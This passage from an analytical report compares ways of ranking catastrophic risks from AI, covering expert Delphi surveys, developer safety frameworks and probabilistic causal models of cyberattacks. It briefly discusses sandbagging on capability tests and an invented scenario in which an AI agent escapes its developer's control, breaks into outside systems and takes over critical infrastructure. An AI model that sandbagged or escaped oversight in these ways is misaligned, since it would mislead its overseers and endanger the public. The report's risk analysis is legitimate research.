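|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiologist | 60–85 | 25–40 | 10–50 |
| Civil liberties lawyer | 40–65 | 20–35 | 70–95 |
| Grid engineer | 50–75 | 45–80 | 5–40 |

Averaging the midpoints would put the pandemic first with 62.5, the takeover second with 45 and the blackout last with about 41. But the lawyer puts the takeover clearly first, the engineer puts it clearly last, and the epidemiologist's range for it overlaps the one for the blackout, so its second place in the average is almost useless to a minister. The separate ranges show that the main dispute is about the takeover, and the interviews show why. If the lawyer thinks a takeover would be permanent and the engineer expects it to collapse within months, they can look for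 evidence on how long it would last.

The Health Council described a related approach, social decision analysis, which also keeps each party's views separate until the end. Participants see each other's answers after every step, and some of their initial differences may turn out to have no good basis.

Neither approach guarantees a ranking that everyone can accept. This is a serious drawback for a minister who needs one soon. However, a group that forces a consensus is only making the minister's choice where the minister can't see it. A map with 20 participants and several dozen risks would also be very hard to read.

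### Learning or conformity?

Rising agreement in the workshops could mean that participants learned from each other or that they went along with the group. Lundberg and Willis tried to separate these explanations by checking how well the first individual rankings and the group rankings predicted the final individual rankings. A difference of one place in the group's ranking was associated with a difference of 0.66 places in a participant's final ranking, compared with 0.36 places for the participant's own first ranking. In four earlier studies, the figure for the group ranged from 0.60 to 0.84.

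People clearly kept some of their original views. But learning and conformity would each probably produce a strong group effect, so the regression can't distinguish between them. Participants said they learned a lot from the discussion and felt free to disagree, though people who conform don't always notice it. A better test would have some participants reread the sheets alone while others discussed them, then compare how much each set of rankings changed.

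*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compares deliberative rankings of homeland security risks with a nationally representative survey and reports evidence that the method works as intended. Recent news had no clear effect on the workshops. For example, concern about hurricanes did not detectably rise after Hurricane Sandy struck between the first and second workshops. But with only 26 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

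Some people may also have more influence because they are comfortable with tables and confident in argument. Fischhoff and Willis point out that any procedure favours those who are fluent in it. They are even more critical of unstructured meetings, where the result can depend on who attends, who controls the agenda and who writes the summary.

### The work behind a short list

The workshops were cheap, with 26 people paid $100 each, but the researchers first had to turn hundreds of technical reports into ten comparable summaries. A government that already has a national risk assessment could reuse much of that work.

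The length of the list is a harder constraint. Studies have usually asked participants to rank between six and 14 risks, because longer lists become confusing. Ten risks form 45 pairs, while the 87 standalone risks in the British register form 3,741. Officials could select ten in advance, but they would then make many of the most important decisions before the discussion began. They could also group the 87 into broad classes, but a participant might then rank "cyber attacks" by imagining only the worst of them.

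Participants also depend on the figures in the sheets and how the experts present them. The Health Council described an experiment in which people chose a route for a power line that might increase the risk of cancer. They were more willing to choose an expensive route that exposed fewer people when they saw the extra cost per electricity user than when they saw the much larger total. They also tended to read the upper limit of the cancer risk as the most likely value. A sheet with low, best and high estimates could mislead people in the same way, so researchers should check what participants think the numbers mean before asking them to rank the risks.

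### When the summary sheet is mostly guesswork

Discussion can improve a ranking by correcting misunderstandings, but it cannot supply evidence that nobody has. Even for some rare natural hazards, the National Research Council notes, minor changes in assumptions can change the estimated risk by orders of magnitude. The sheet for an AI-assisted takeover would have to give a range at least as wide, and participants would probably focus on whatever best estimate the experts gave.

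In such a case, agreement would be poor evidence that the ranking was right. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament studied extinction risks for months without changing each other's views much. If a workshop of ordinary citizens agreed on the same risks in an afternoon, it would more likely be because they had all read the same sheet than because they had discovered something the forecasters missed. Researchers could check by giving similar groups different sheets, one with a sceptic's estimate of the takeover's probability and one with a pessimist's. If the takeover moved from last place to first, the ranking would mostly reflect the estimate on the sheet.

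## How have catastrophic risks from AI been ranked so far?

Researchers have often asked how dangerous AI is as a whole, but they have seldom ranked its dangers against each other. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published an early attempt, a survey of AI safety and governance researchers. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a superintelligent system taking control, a war and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably about which was the most likely.

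A question of this kind can rank scenarios even when people disagree about the overall danger. Someone who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% may both think that war is a more likely cause than misuse. But the answers can't show whether AI deserves more attention than pandemics, and they leave out catastrophes that humanity would recover from.

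### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues, led by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ranked a much wider range of dangers in a Delphi study that ran from September to November 2025. They published the results in June 2026. The study's 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds.

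The list of 24 risks came from MIT's AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The list includes discrimination, fraud, job losses and AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, to show how bad the harm might be over the next five years. An expert might put 60 points on "minor", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The severity levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear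 in the table.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
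| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The next table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-replication, whether a person or an AI uses them. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

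| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

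Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, that number fell to five, but no risk fell below 5%. Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points.

Mitigations also changed the order. Environmental harm did not have one of the five highest mean severities under business as usual, but with mitigations it tied with dangerous capabilities and weapons at a 12% chance of catastrophe. Inequality and unemployment tied with power centralization at 11%. Competitive dynamics fell well below all of them. A government that expects cheap safety measures to go ahead anyway would have different priorities from one that expects no action.

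Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the largest risks fell most. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, measures against them may already be under way, or a high probability may have further to fall. The last reason can't explain the whole pattern, because power centralization started slightly higher than competitive dynamics and fell less. One rater thought developers could slow the race quite easily, for instance by forming a shared insurance company that would police its members' safety. Another thought power centralization would persist because the companies developing AI are the best placed to profit from it. But different experts rated the two risks, and they may have imagined different measures, since the researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short.

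### How firm is the order?

The 95% intervals show how much an average might have differed if the researchers had recruited a different group of similar experts. A probability between 17% and 18% lies inside all five intervals, so the data do not reliably order the risks from first to fifth.

Two risks can differ even when their intervals overlap. Dangerous capabilities lead false information by 8.7 percentage points. If two separate panels had rated them, the interval for this difference would run from about 2 to 15 points, so the panel probably considered dangerous capabilities more likely to cause a catastrophe. The same rough calculation can't separate dangerous capabilities from weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization or competitive dynamics. The intervals also account only for uncertainty from the choice of experts, so they would be just as narrow if the whole panel had overestimated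 every risk.

The order also depends on the measure. Competitive dynamics tie for first on mean severity but rank fourth of the five on the chance of catastrophe. The paper's main list uses mean severity, while MIT's *Severity Rankings*, an interactive page with the same data, by default sorts the risks by the share of points on "catastrophic".

As a third measure, all the experts, whatever their field, chose up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Experts may have chosen risks prominent in the news or worried about harms the severity scale doesn't capture, such as weaker social ties. The two rankings also came from different groups, since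 only 111 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in overreliance.

### What a mean severity conceals

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, another page from the project, explains how to calculate the mean. Each level's number is multiplied by its share of the points:

S = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

Here p₁ is the share on "negligible" and p₅ is the share on "catastrophic". Suppose one risk is certain to do "substantial" harm, so p₃ is 1 and S is 3. Another has an even chance of "negligible" or "catastrophic" harm, so S is also 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. If the harm is measured in lives, the first risk will kill or injure at most 99 people, while the second has an expected loss of at least 500,000 lives.

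The formula averages ratings on an ordinal scale, so a step from "minor" to "substantial" counts as much as one from "severe" to "catastrophic", although the second can involve thousands of times as many deaths. This makes mean severity a poor way to rank catastrophes, though it is a reasonable summary for someone who cares about ordinary and extreme harms alike.

MIT FutureTech's chart makes the problem worse by plotting mean severity against the chance of at least "substantial" harm. The two invented risks have the same mean severity, but the first has a 100% chance of at least substantial harm and the second only 50%, so the first appears higher on the chart, as if it were more serious.

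Ranking risks by the chance of catastrophe avoids averaging the levels and suits this purpose better. But the top level, like the British register's, has no upper limit. The averages may also depend heavily on a few high estimates, since Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how many points to put on "catastrophic". They have published the data, so other researchers can check whether this is the case.

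### What counted as a catastrophe?

The levels are far from equivalent across kinds of harm, a weakness the researchers concede. The threshold for "catastrophic" matches a million deaths with $100 billion, which would make one death as bad as losing $100,000. The top of the "severe" level matches a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. At the top of the "substantial" level, the figure is about $1 million per death.

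Financial losses could therefore reach the "catastrophic" level much more easily than deaths could. One rater pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion, even if society was flourishing. In comments on cyberattacks and fraud, raters put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, presumably by spreading $100 billion over five years, and argued that losses had already passed it. An expert who reads the scale this way can predict a "catastrophe" without expecting any single disaster.

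Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after six people tested the survey, because some existing harms, such as cybercrime, already cost more than $10 billion each year. But they left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion belonged to no level. One rater asked which level to use for them. The researchers acknowledge the gap, but say a sixth level would have made the survey harder to answer without much gain in precision. Extending "severe" to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level.

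The researchers defend their scale by arguing that any single scale for 24 risks will be imprecise, and that leaving out harms such as lost privacy would be worse. This is fair, but it doesn't justify the 10% threshold because, as they note, small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. The number 18 should therefore not carry much weight. A survey that asked separately about the chance of a million deaths and the chance of an authoritarian lock-in would have avoided most of the problem, but would have needed more questions.

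Harm to AI systems themselves, one of the 24 risks, did not fit the scale. Saeri and colleagues told experts to adapt the column for human rights, and many struggled to do so. The risk received low ratings, but the researchers left it out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude that experts thought it unimportant.

### One danger under several headings

The two risks ranked most likely to cause a catastrophe, "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", may partly be the same danger. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under either. The study's supplement describes the 24 categories as designed to be mutually exclusive, but according to a footnote in the main paper, these two overlap, and the compilers put each risk in the most relevant category without treating the categories as exclusive.

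Some categories of risk cause others. A race between developers, for example, does harm mainly through the unsafe systems it produces. Experts differed on whether to count such indirect harm. One rater gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, while another gave lack of transparency a low chance of any harm because other categories already covered its consequences. If raters of different risks follow different rules, a risk that causes others may rank high or low for reasons unrelated to its size.

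Overlap also means the results can't be added up. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. But if the same catastrophe would count under many of the headings, the overall chance could be little more than the highest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this overall chance, and they warn against inferring it because the outcomes are probably correlated. They kept the categories broad because the survey was already long and a finer list would have been too much work for the experts.

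### Who rated the risks, and when

The experts knew about AI risks but had no record of accurate forecasting. Some had volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues accept that these volunteers may be more worried than other experts. People may also worry most about the subject they study. If that tendency is stronger in some fields than others, it could change the ranking of the risks as well as the general level of the estimates. Researchers could test this by asking all the experts to rate a few risks outside their own fields.

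Earlier forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths instead of one million. The gap therefore doesn't show that either group was wrong.

MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. The full paper supports a similar claim with two American guidelines on tolerable risk, one of them for dam safety. But it says that its percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The percentages are a good reason to investigate a risk and take precautions, but they don't establish that AI has exceeded a dam-safety limit.

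The ratings also predate the AI incidents of 2026. In August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Experts asked today might well give cyberattacks a higher probability, but they might also overreact to recent news, which is a reason not to simply adjust the 2025 figures upwards. The best way to find out how their judgments have changed is to repeat the survey with the same questions, and Saeri and colleagues propose tracking such changes over time.

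### Profiles and pathways without numbers

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) qualitatively described six risks on seven dimensions. The risks were cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage, geopolitical conflict, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. He defined a catastrophe as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The table shows three of the risk profiles.

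| Dimension | Question | CBRN weapons | Sudden loss of control | Geopolitical conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone intend the harm? | Yes | Variable | No |
| Competency | Does harm come from AI succeeding or failing? | Succeeding | Succeeding | Variable |
| Entity | Who acts? | Humans | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several? | One | One | Variable |
| Linearity | Is the causal path simple? | Yes | Yes | No |
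| Reach | Does harm extend to people outside the activity? | No | No | Yes |
| Order | Is the harm direct? | Yes | Yes | No |

The profiles can help a planner choose a response. Checking customers' identities may stop someone who wants a weapon, but it does nothing about an international arms race. For risks with complicated causal paths, Chin recommends examining how the whole system can fail, in addition to checking each component.

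Some of the labels are doubtful. A biological weapon can kill people who had nothing to do with making or using it, yet the profile limits the harm to those directly involved. The text describes the competency and order of gradual loss of control as "variable", while the summary table lists the risk as "competent" and "first-order". Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

He also traced a causal pathway for each risk, from a hazard through an event to its consequences. In the biological example, a developer releases an AI tool for designing organisms, and a malicious person uses it to help design, produce and release a pathogen. Governments or companies can intervene early, by limiting what the tool can do, or late, by preparing for a pandemic. Gradual loss of control is harder to stop early, because it begins with useful AI systems that most people want. As these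 systems replace human workers, people may lose their income and eventually their influence. Most protection has to come later, through decisions about how society uses AI and supports people who lose their jobs.

Chin also gives a historical comparison for each risk. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people, and the "flash crash" of 2010 briefly erased almost $1 trillion from the stock market. These cases show that some steps in the pathways are possible, but not how likely a far larger disaster is. Chin assigns no probability or severity to any of the six risks, so his work describes them without ranking them. The profiles of CBRN weapons and cyberattacks differ only in who acts, and nothing in them shows which risk is more dangerous.

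### Criteria that filter

AI developers have to decide which dangers to test for before they release a model. OpenAI's main document for this is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the framework, a capability qualifies for tracking if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means AI adds a danger that did not exist before.

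The capability has to meet all five criteria, according to The Decoder. Three categories currently do: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also studies "research categories," which it understands less well or can't yet test properly. These include autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself without human help, and sandbagging, in which a system deliberately underperforms on a test.

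The criteria determine which capabilities go on the list but do not rank them. OpenAI uses levels within each category, such as "High" and "Critical", to help decide which safeguards a model needs. These levels don't show whether a critical cyber capability is worse than a critical biological one.

A filter that requires a risk to meet every criterion can exclude a very large risk for failing just one. A danger that might end human civilisation would fail if nobody knew how to measure it, while a much smaller one with a good test could pass. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable threats. OpenAI has a practical reason for the restriction, since a company can't enforce a limit on a capability it can't test. But whether a threat is measurable depends on the available tests rather than the size of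 the danger, so the tracked categories are not necessarily the three worst risks.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a different list of four systemic risks, as Chin reports: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, the selection of risks takes into account whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities, has a significant impact, develops quickly, sets off further harms, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people or events to do disproportionate damage. These traits could serve as criteria in an MCDA, but the Code gives them no scores or weights, so it also only filters risks and does not rank the four against each other.

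The two lists differ on manipulation. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk when it revised its framework in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the EU Code and Californian law, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

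### What each list leaves out

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a broad range of risks but does not rank them, so the order of its chapters is not an order of importance. Saeri and colleagues call the series a catalogue of threats ranging from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control. Such a review can summarise the evidence on each threat without claiming that the threats are comparable.

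The next table shows how the other approaches treat six dangers. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages are the Delphi panel's estimates of the chance of catastrophe under business as usual.

| Danger | Delphi study | OpenAI's framework | EU Code | Chin's profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 21.0%, together with cyberattacks | Tracked | Listed | Included |
| Cyberattacks | 21.0%, together with weapons | Tracked | Listed | Included |
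| Loss of control of AI | About 17%, as "AI misalignment" | Partly covered | Listed | Included twice |
| Mass manipulation | Third most common concern | Not tracked | Listed | No profile |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | Not tracked | Not listed | No profile |
| Environmental damage | 12% with mitigations | Not tracked | Not listed | Included |

Weapons and cyberattacks appear in every column, which makes them a sensible minimum for any developer to test. But Chin included both partly because AI companies already tested for them, so his list isn't independent evidence for the companies' choice.

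Concentration of power is near the top of the Delphi ranking by both severity and concern, but neither OpenAI's tracked categories nor the EU's four risks include it. A framework for testing models can reasonably leave it out, because tests of a single model can't measure how much wealth or political influence its owner will gain. But a government that copied a developer's list would miss one of the dangers it is best placed to address, for instance through competition law.

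The Delphi panel also rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. For nearly all 24 risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received similarly high ratings. These are moral and political judgments as well as technical ones, but they suggest that experts expect developers to deal with many more risks than the three that OpenAI tracks.

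## Can AI catastrophe scenarios be given numbers through causal models?

Chin traced how six AI catastrophes could unfold but gave them no probabilities, while the MIT panel gave probabilities for broad categories of risk without tracing how the harm would happen. An analyst can do both with a causal model by splitting a scenario into steps, estimating the probability of each step and using those estimates to calculate the overall probability. Anyone who doubts the result can then look for the step they disagree with.

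### Trees and networks

Nuclear engineers were the first to use such models on a large scale. In its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure from the probabilities of smaller ones, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Engineers call this approach probabilistic risk assessment.

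A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes. Suppose criminals must get into a company's network and then spread through it to hold its files to ransom. An "AND" gate joins these two steps because both are necessary. The criminals could get in by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and an "OR" gate joins these because either is enough. With invented figures, tricking an employee works 20% of the time and exploiting a flaw works 10% of the time. If the criminals try both and the results are independent, they get in with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. If they then have a 50% chance of spreading, the attack succeeds 14% of the time.

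An event tree runs forwards from an initial event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. Once the criminals have locked the files, for example, the tree branches on whether the company has a usable backup and whether it pays. Each path through the tree is a scenario with its own probability and loss, so a finished event tree is a set of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets.

A Bayesian network is more flexible. It has a node for each event or condition and an arrow wherever one changes the probability of another, so a single node for the attacker's skill can influence every step of the attack. The analyst can also update the whole network when new evidence arrives. But a network can require many estimates. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Standard networks also can't contain loops, as Jackson and colleagues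 point out, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

### A method tried on cybercrime

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method. The analyst chooses scenarios, splits each into measurable parts, estimates the risk without AI, picks tests that indicate what an AI system can do, estimates how AI would change each part, and combines the estimates in a simulation. SaferAI, the research organisation behind the method, also led its first large application. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyber attack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states.

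Each model has four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 7.5%, the expected loss triples to $600 million. The extra $400 million is the added risk from AI, called uplift.

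The probability of success is a product of several steps, such as getting into a network and spreading through it. The researchers estimated the figures without AI from crime statistics and case studies, mostly from before criminals adopted AI widely. A specialist then reviewed each model. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the check covered only one person, in a field with plenty of data.

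The researchers then linked AI systems to crime using two benchmarks, which are sets of standard tasks for testing AI systems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each factor, experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated what the factor would be if criminals had an AI system that could solve tasks up to that difficulty but usually failed at harder ones. This method avoids the common shortcut in AI safety of treating a test score as a measure of danger. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* argues that such a score is an input to a risk model, not its output.

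Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached made these estimates, using the IDEA protocol. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, because even that required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

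A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates by repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Using one expert per run preserves any general optimism or pessimism, which would partly cancel out if runs mixed the experts' answers.

### What the nine models can support

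In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss. The researchers had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so most of the models were likely to show an increase. The largest proportional increase was for phishing (sending fraudulent emails) by amateurs. But neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the language model had to infer skill at writing emails from skill at hacking.

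In the remaining two models, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The language model had argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as damage, they calculated the mean from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b of a fitted distribution:

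mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

Suppose that, without AI, an attack does between $0.1 million and $5 million of damage, most likely $0.5 million, with a mean of about $1.2 million. If the language model raises the most likely value to $0.6 million but narrows the range to between $0.3 million and $1.2 million, the mean falls to $0.65 million. The expected damage appears to fall by almost half even though the most likely value has risen. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the originals, so the two reductions may be weak evidence about crime.

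The language model can be compared with people only on the ransomware scenario, which both assessed. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value.

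Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the causal models could still help to set priorities. The models could do this if the language model's errors were about the same size in every scenario, and nobody can check that without human estimates for more than one scenario. The models are more useful for finding where people disagree. An insurer and an AI developer who dispute the total for ransomware can find that they agree on the success rate and differ only on how many new criminals AI will attract.

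The method is harder to apply to catastrophes. If an attack has never happened, the starting numbers of attackers and attempts are zero, and multiplying them by any uplift still gives zero. The analyst has to invent absolute numbers instead, which Murray and colleagues call a different challenge. They think the method could cover biological weapons and loss of control, but they make no such claim for slower harms such as labour market disruption.

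The simulation shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year, so the result also isn't an exceedance curve. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, and any ranking of catastrophes would need to do so.

### Adapting nuclear risk assessment

In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues published an adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment to AI. The nuclear version assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a plant might fail. This is a poor assumption for an AI system that people use for almost anything, so assessors using the adaptation put more effort into searching for hazards. According to Jackson and colleagues, they work through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its access and tools allow it to do, and the areas of society it could affect. They ask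 what harm could follow if the system is good or bad at something, then trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

The probabilities are coarser than in the SaferAI method. Murray and colleagues report that the approach multiplies three of them:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors place likelihood and harm in bands on a ten-level matrix that runs up to global catastrophe, and collect the results in a report card. The wide bands suit the weak evidence, but they don't rank risks that fall in the same band.

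The SaferAI method examines a few scenarios in detail, while the adaptation searches widely and makes rough estimates. Murray and colleagues call the choice of scenarios the adaptation produces "potentially overwhelming", which is a fair concern for a small team. But a team that starts with nine familiar crimes is unlikely to discover one that nobody has thought of. An analyst ranking catastrophes could use the wide search to draw up the list and the detailed models to rank the few entries whose order matters most.

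### How uncertainty multiplies

Splitting a scenario into steps makes each probability easier to estimate but doesn't make the overall estimate precise. In an invented scenario, an AI agent escapes its developer's control and causes a mass disaster within ten years. Experts estimate the probability of each step at between 10% and 50%, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The table shows the product of the lowest estimates and the product of the highest.

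| Step | Lowest total so far | Highest total so far |
|---|---|---|
| An agent goes beyond the limits its developer set | 10% | 50% |
| It breaks into outside computers | 1% | 25% |
| It stays there despite efforts to remove it | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| It takes over systems that a country depends on | 0.01% | 6.3% |
| The disruption kills over a million people | 0.001% | 3.1% |

The probability estimate for each of the five steps is uncertain by a factor of five, so their product is uncertain by a factor of 3,125. Learning the exact probability of one step would still leave the product uncertain by a factor of 625.

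A simulation usually gives a narrower range, because the experts are unlikely to be at the same extreme on every step. If all values within each range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale and the errors are unrelated, 90% of the simulated totals lie between about 0.01% and 0.3%, a factor of about 30. If instead an expert who is too pessimistic about one step is equally pessimistic about the rest, the 90% range runs from about 0.0015% to 2%, a factor of about 1,400. With either range, an analyst could not confidently rank this scenario above or below an equally harmful one with a probability of 0.1%.

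Murray and colleagues believe their simulations make it possible to state totals with high confidence. That confidence depends on the structure of the model, because a simulation can include an expert's doubt about a step but not doubt about whether the model has the right steps.

### Linked steps

Many models assume that steps are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that writes good malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. In another invented case, half of all attackers are skilled and have a 50% chance of succeeding at each of five steps, while the other half are unskilled and have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 30%, so a model that treats the steps as independent gives a 0.24% chance of completing all five. But the skilled attackers complete all five 3.1% of the time and the unskilled ones almost never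 do, so the overall success rate is about 1.6%, more than six times as high.

The error comes from using the same 30% at every step. Five-sixths of the attackers who get through the first step are skilled, so the average chance at the second step is 43%, and it keeps rising at later steps. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts to estimate each step on the assumption that the attacker has completed the previous one. This corrects the calculation if the experts consider only the attackers who got that far, which is not easy for a long attack.

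Ignoring dependence between alternative routes has the opposite effect and overstates the risk. If two routes into a network each work 20% of the time and are independent, an attacker who tries both gets in 36% of the time. If both depend on the same weak password, the chance stays at 20%. An analyst therefore can't correct for dependence by simply raising or lowering the total.

The SaferAI models leave out some links between factors, such as the one between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although an easier crime would probably attract more criminals. Modelling every link would be laborious, because the number of pairs of factors grows much faster than the number of factors. The most troublesome link may be the models' shared reliance on AI test scores. If AI systems deliberately underperform on the tests, every risk estimate based on the scores will be too low. Murray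 and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would outweigh any other factor in their models.

### Missing routes

A model also underestimates risk if it omits routes to the same harm. Analysts can allow for these by adding a "leak" term, which serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. If three independent routes each have a 1% chance, the total is about 3%. Adding a 5% leak raises the total to nearly 8%, so the leak, which has no causal detail, would contribute more than the three routes combined. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have not included every route but set the leak to zero for simplicity.

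A workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues concluded that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk. But a model that leaves out some routes to harm gives a lower bound only if it doesn't overestimate the risk from the routes it includes. Murray and colleagues, for example, assume that criminals have unrestricted access to an AI system's dangerous abilities and leave out new measures that defenders might take, both of which tend to raise the estimate.

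Missing routes are a particular problem for rankings because some risks have been studied much more than others. If one team models 20 routes to a pandemic and another models two routes to an AI takeover, the pandemic may rank higher partly because its team had more time.

### Dark speculation

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose finding missing routes to catastrophe by combining fiction with insurance underwriting. Writers produce detailed stories of catastrophes, underwriters estimate each one's probability and the loss it would cause, and the cycle repeats. The method is meant to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened.

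The starting point is a standard insurance model, in which X(t) is the total loss up to time t:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, catastrophes occur at a constant average rate and their losses are independent. For example, if a type of catastrophe happens once in 50 years on average and costs $10 billion each time (both figures are invented), the expected loss over ten years is 0.2 × $10 billion, or $2 billion. A later version of the model also includes gradual gains and losses between catastrophes. Even the simple version requires some idea of how large the losses could be, and therefore of what could go wrong.

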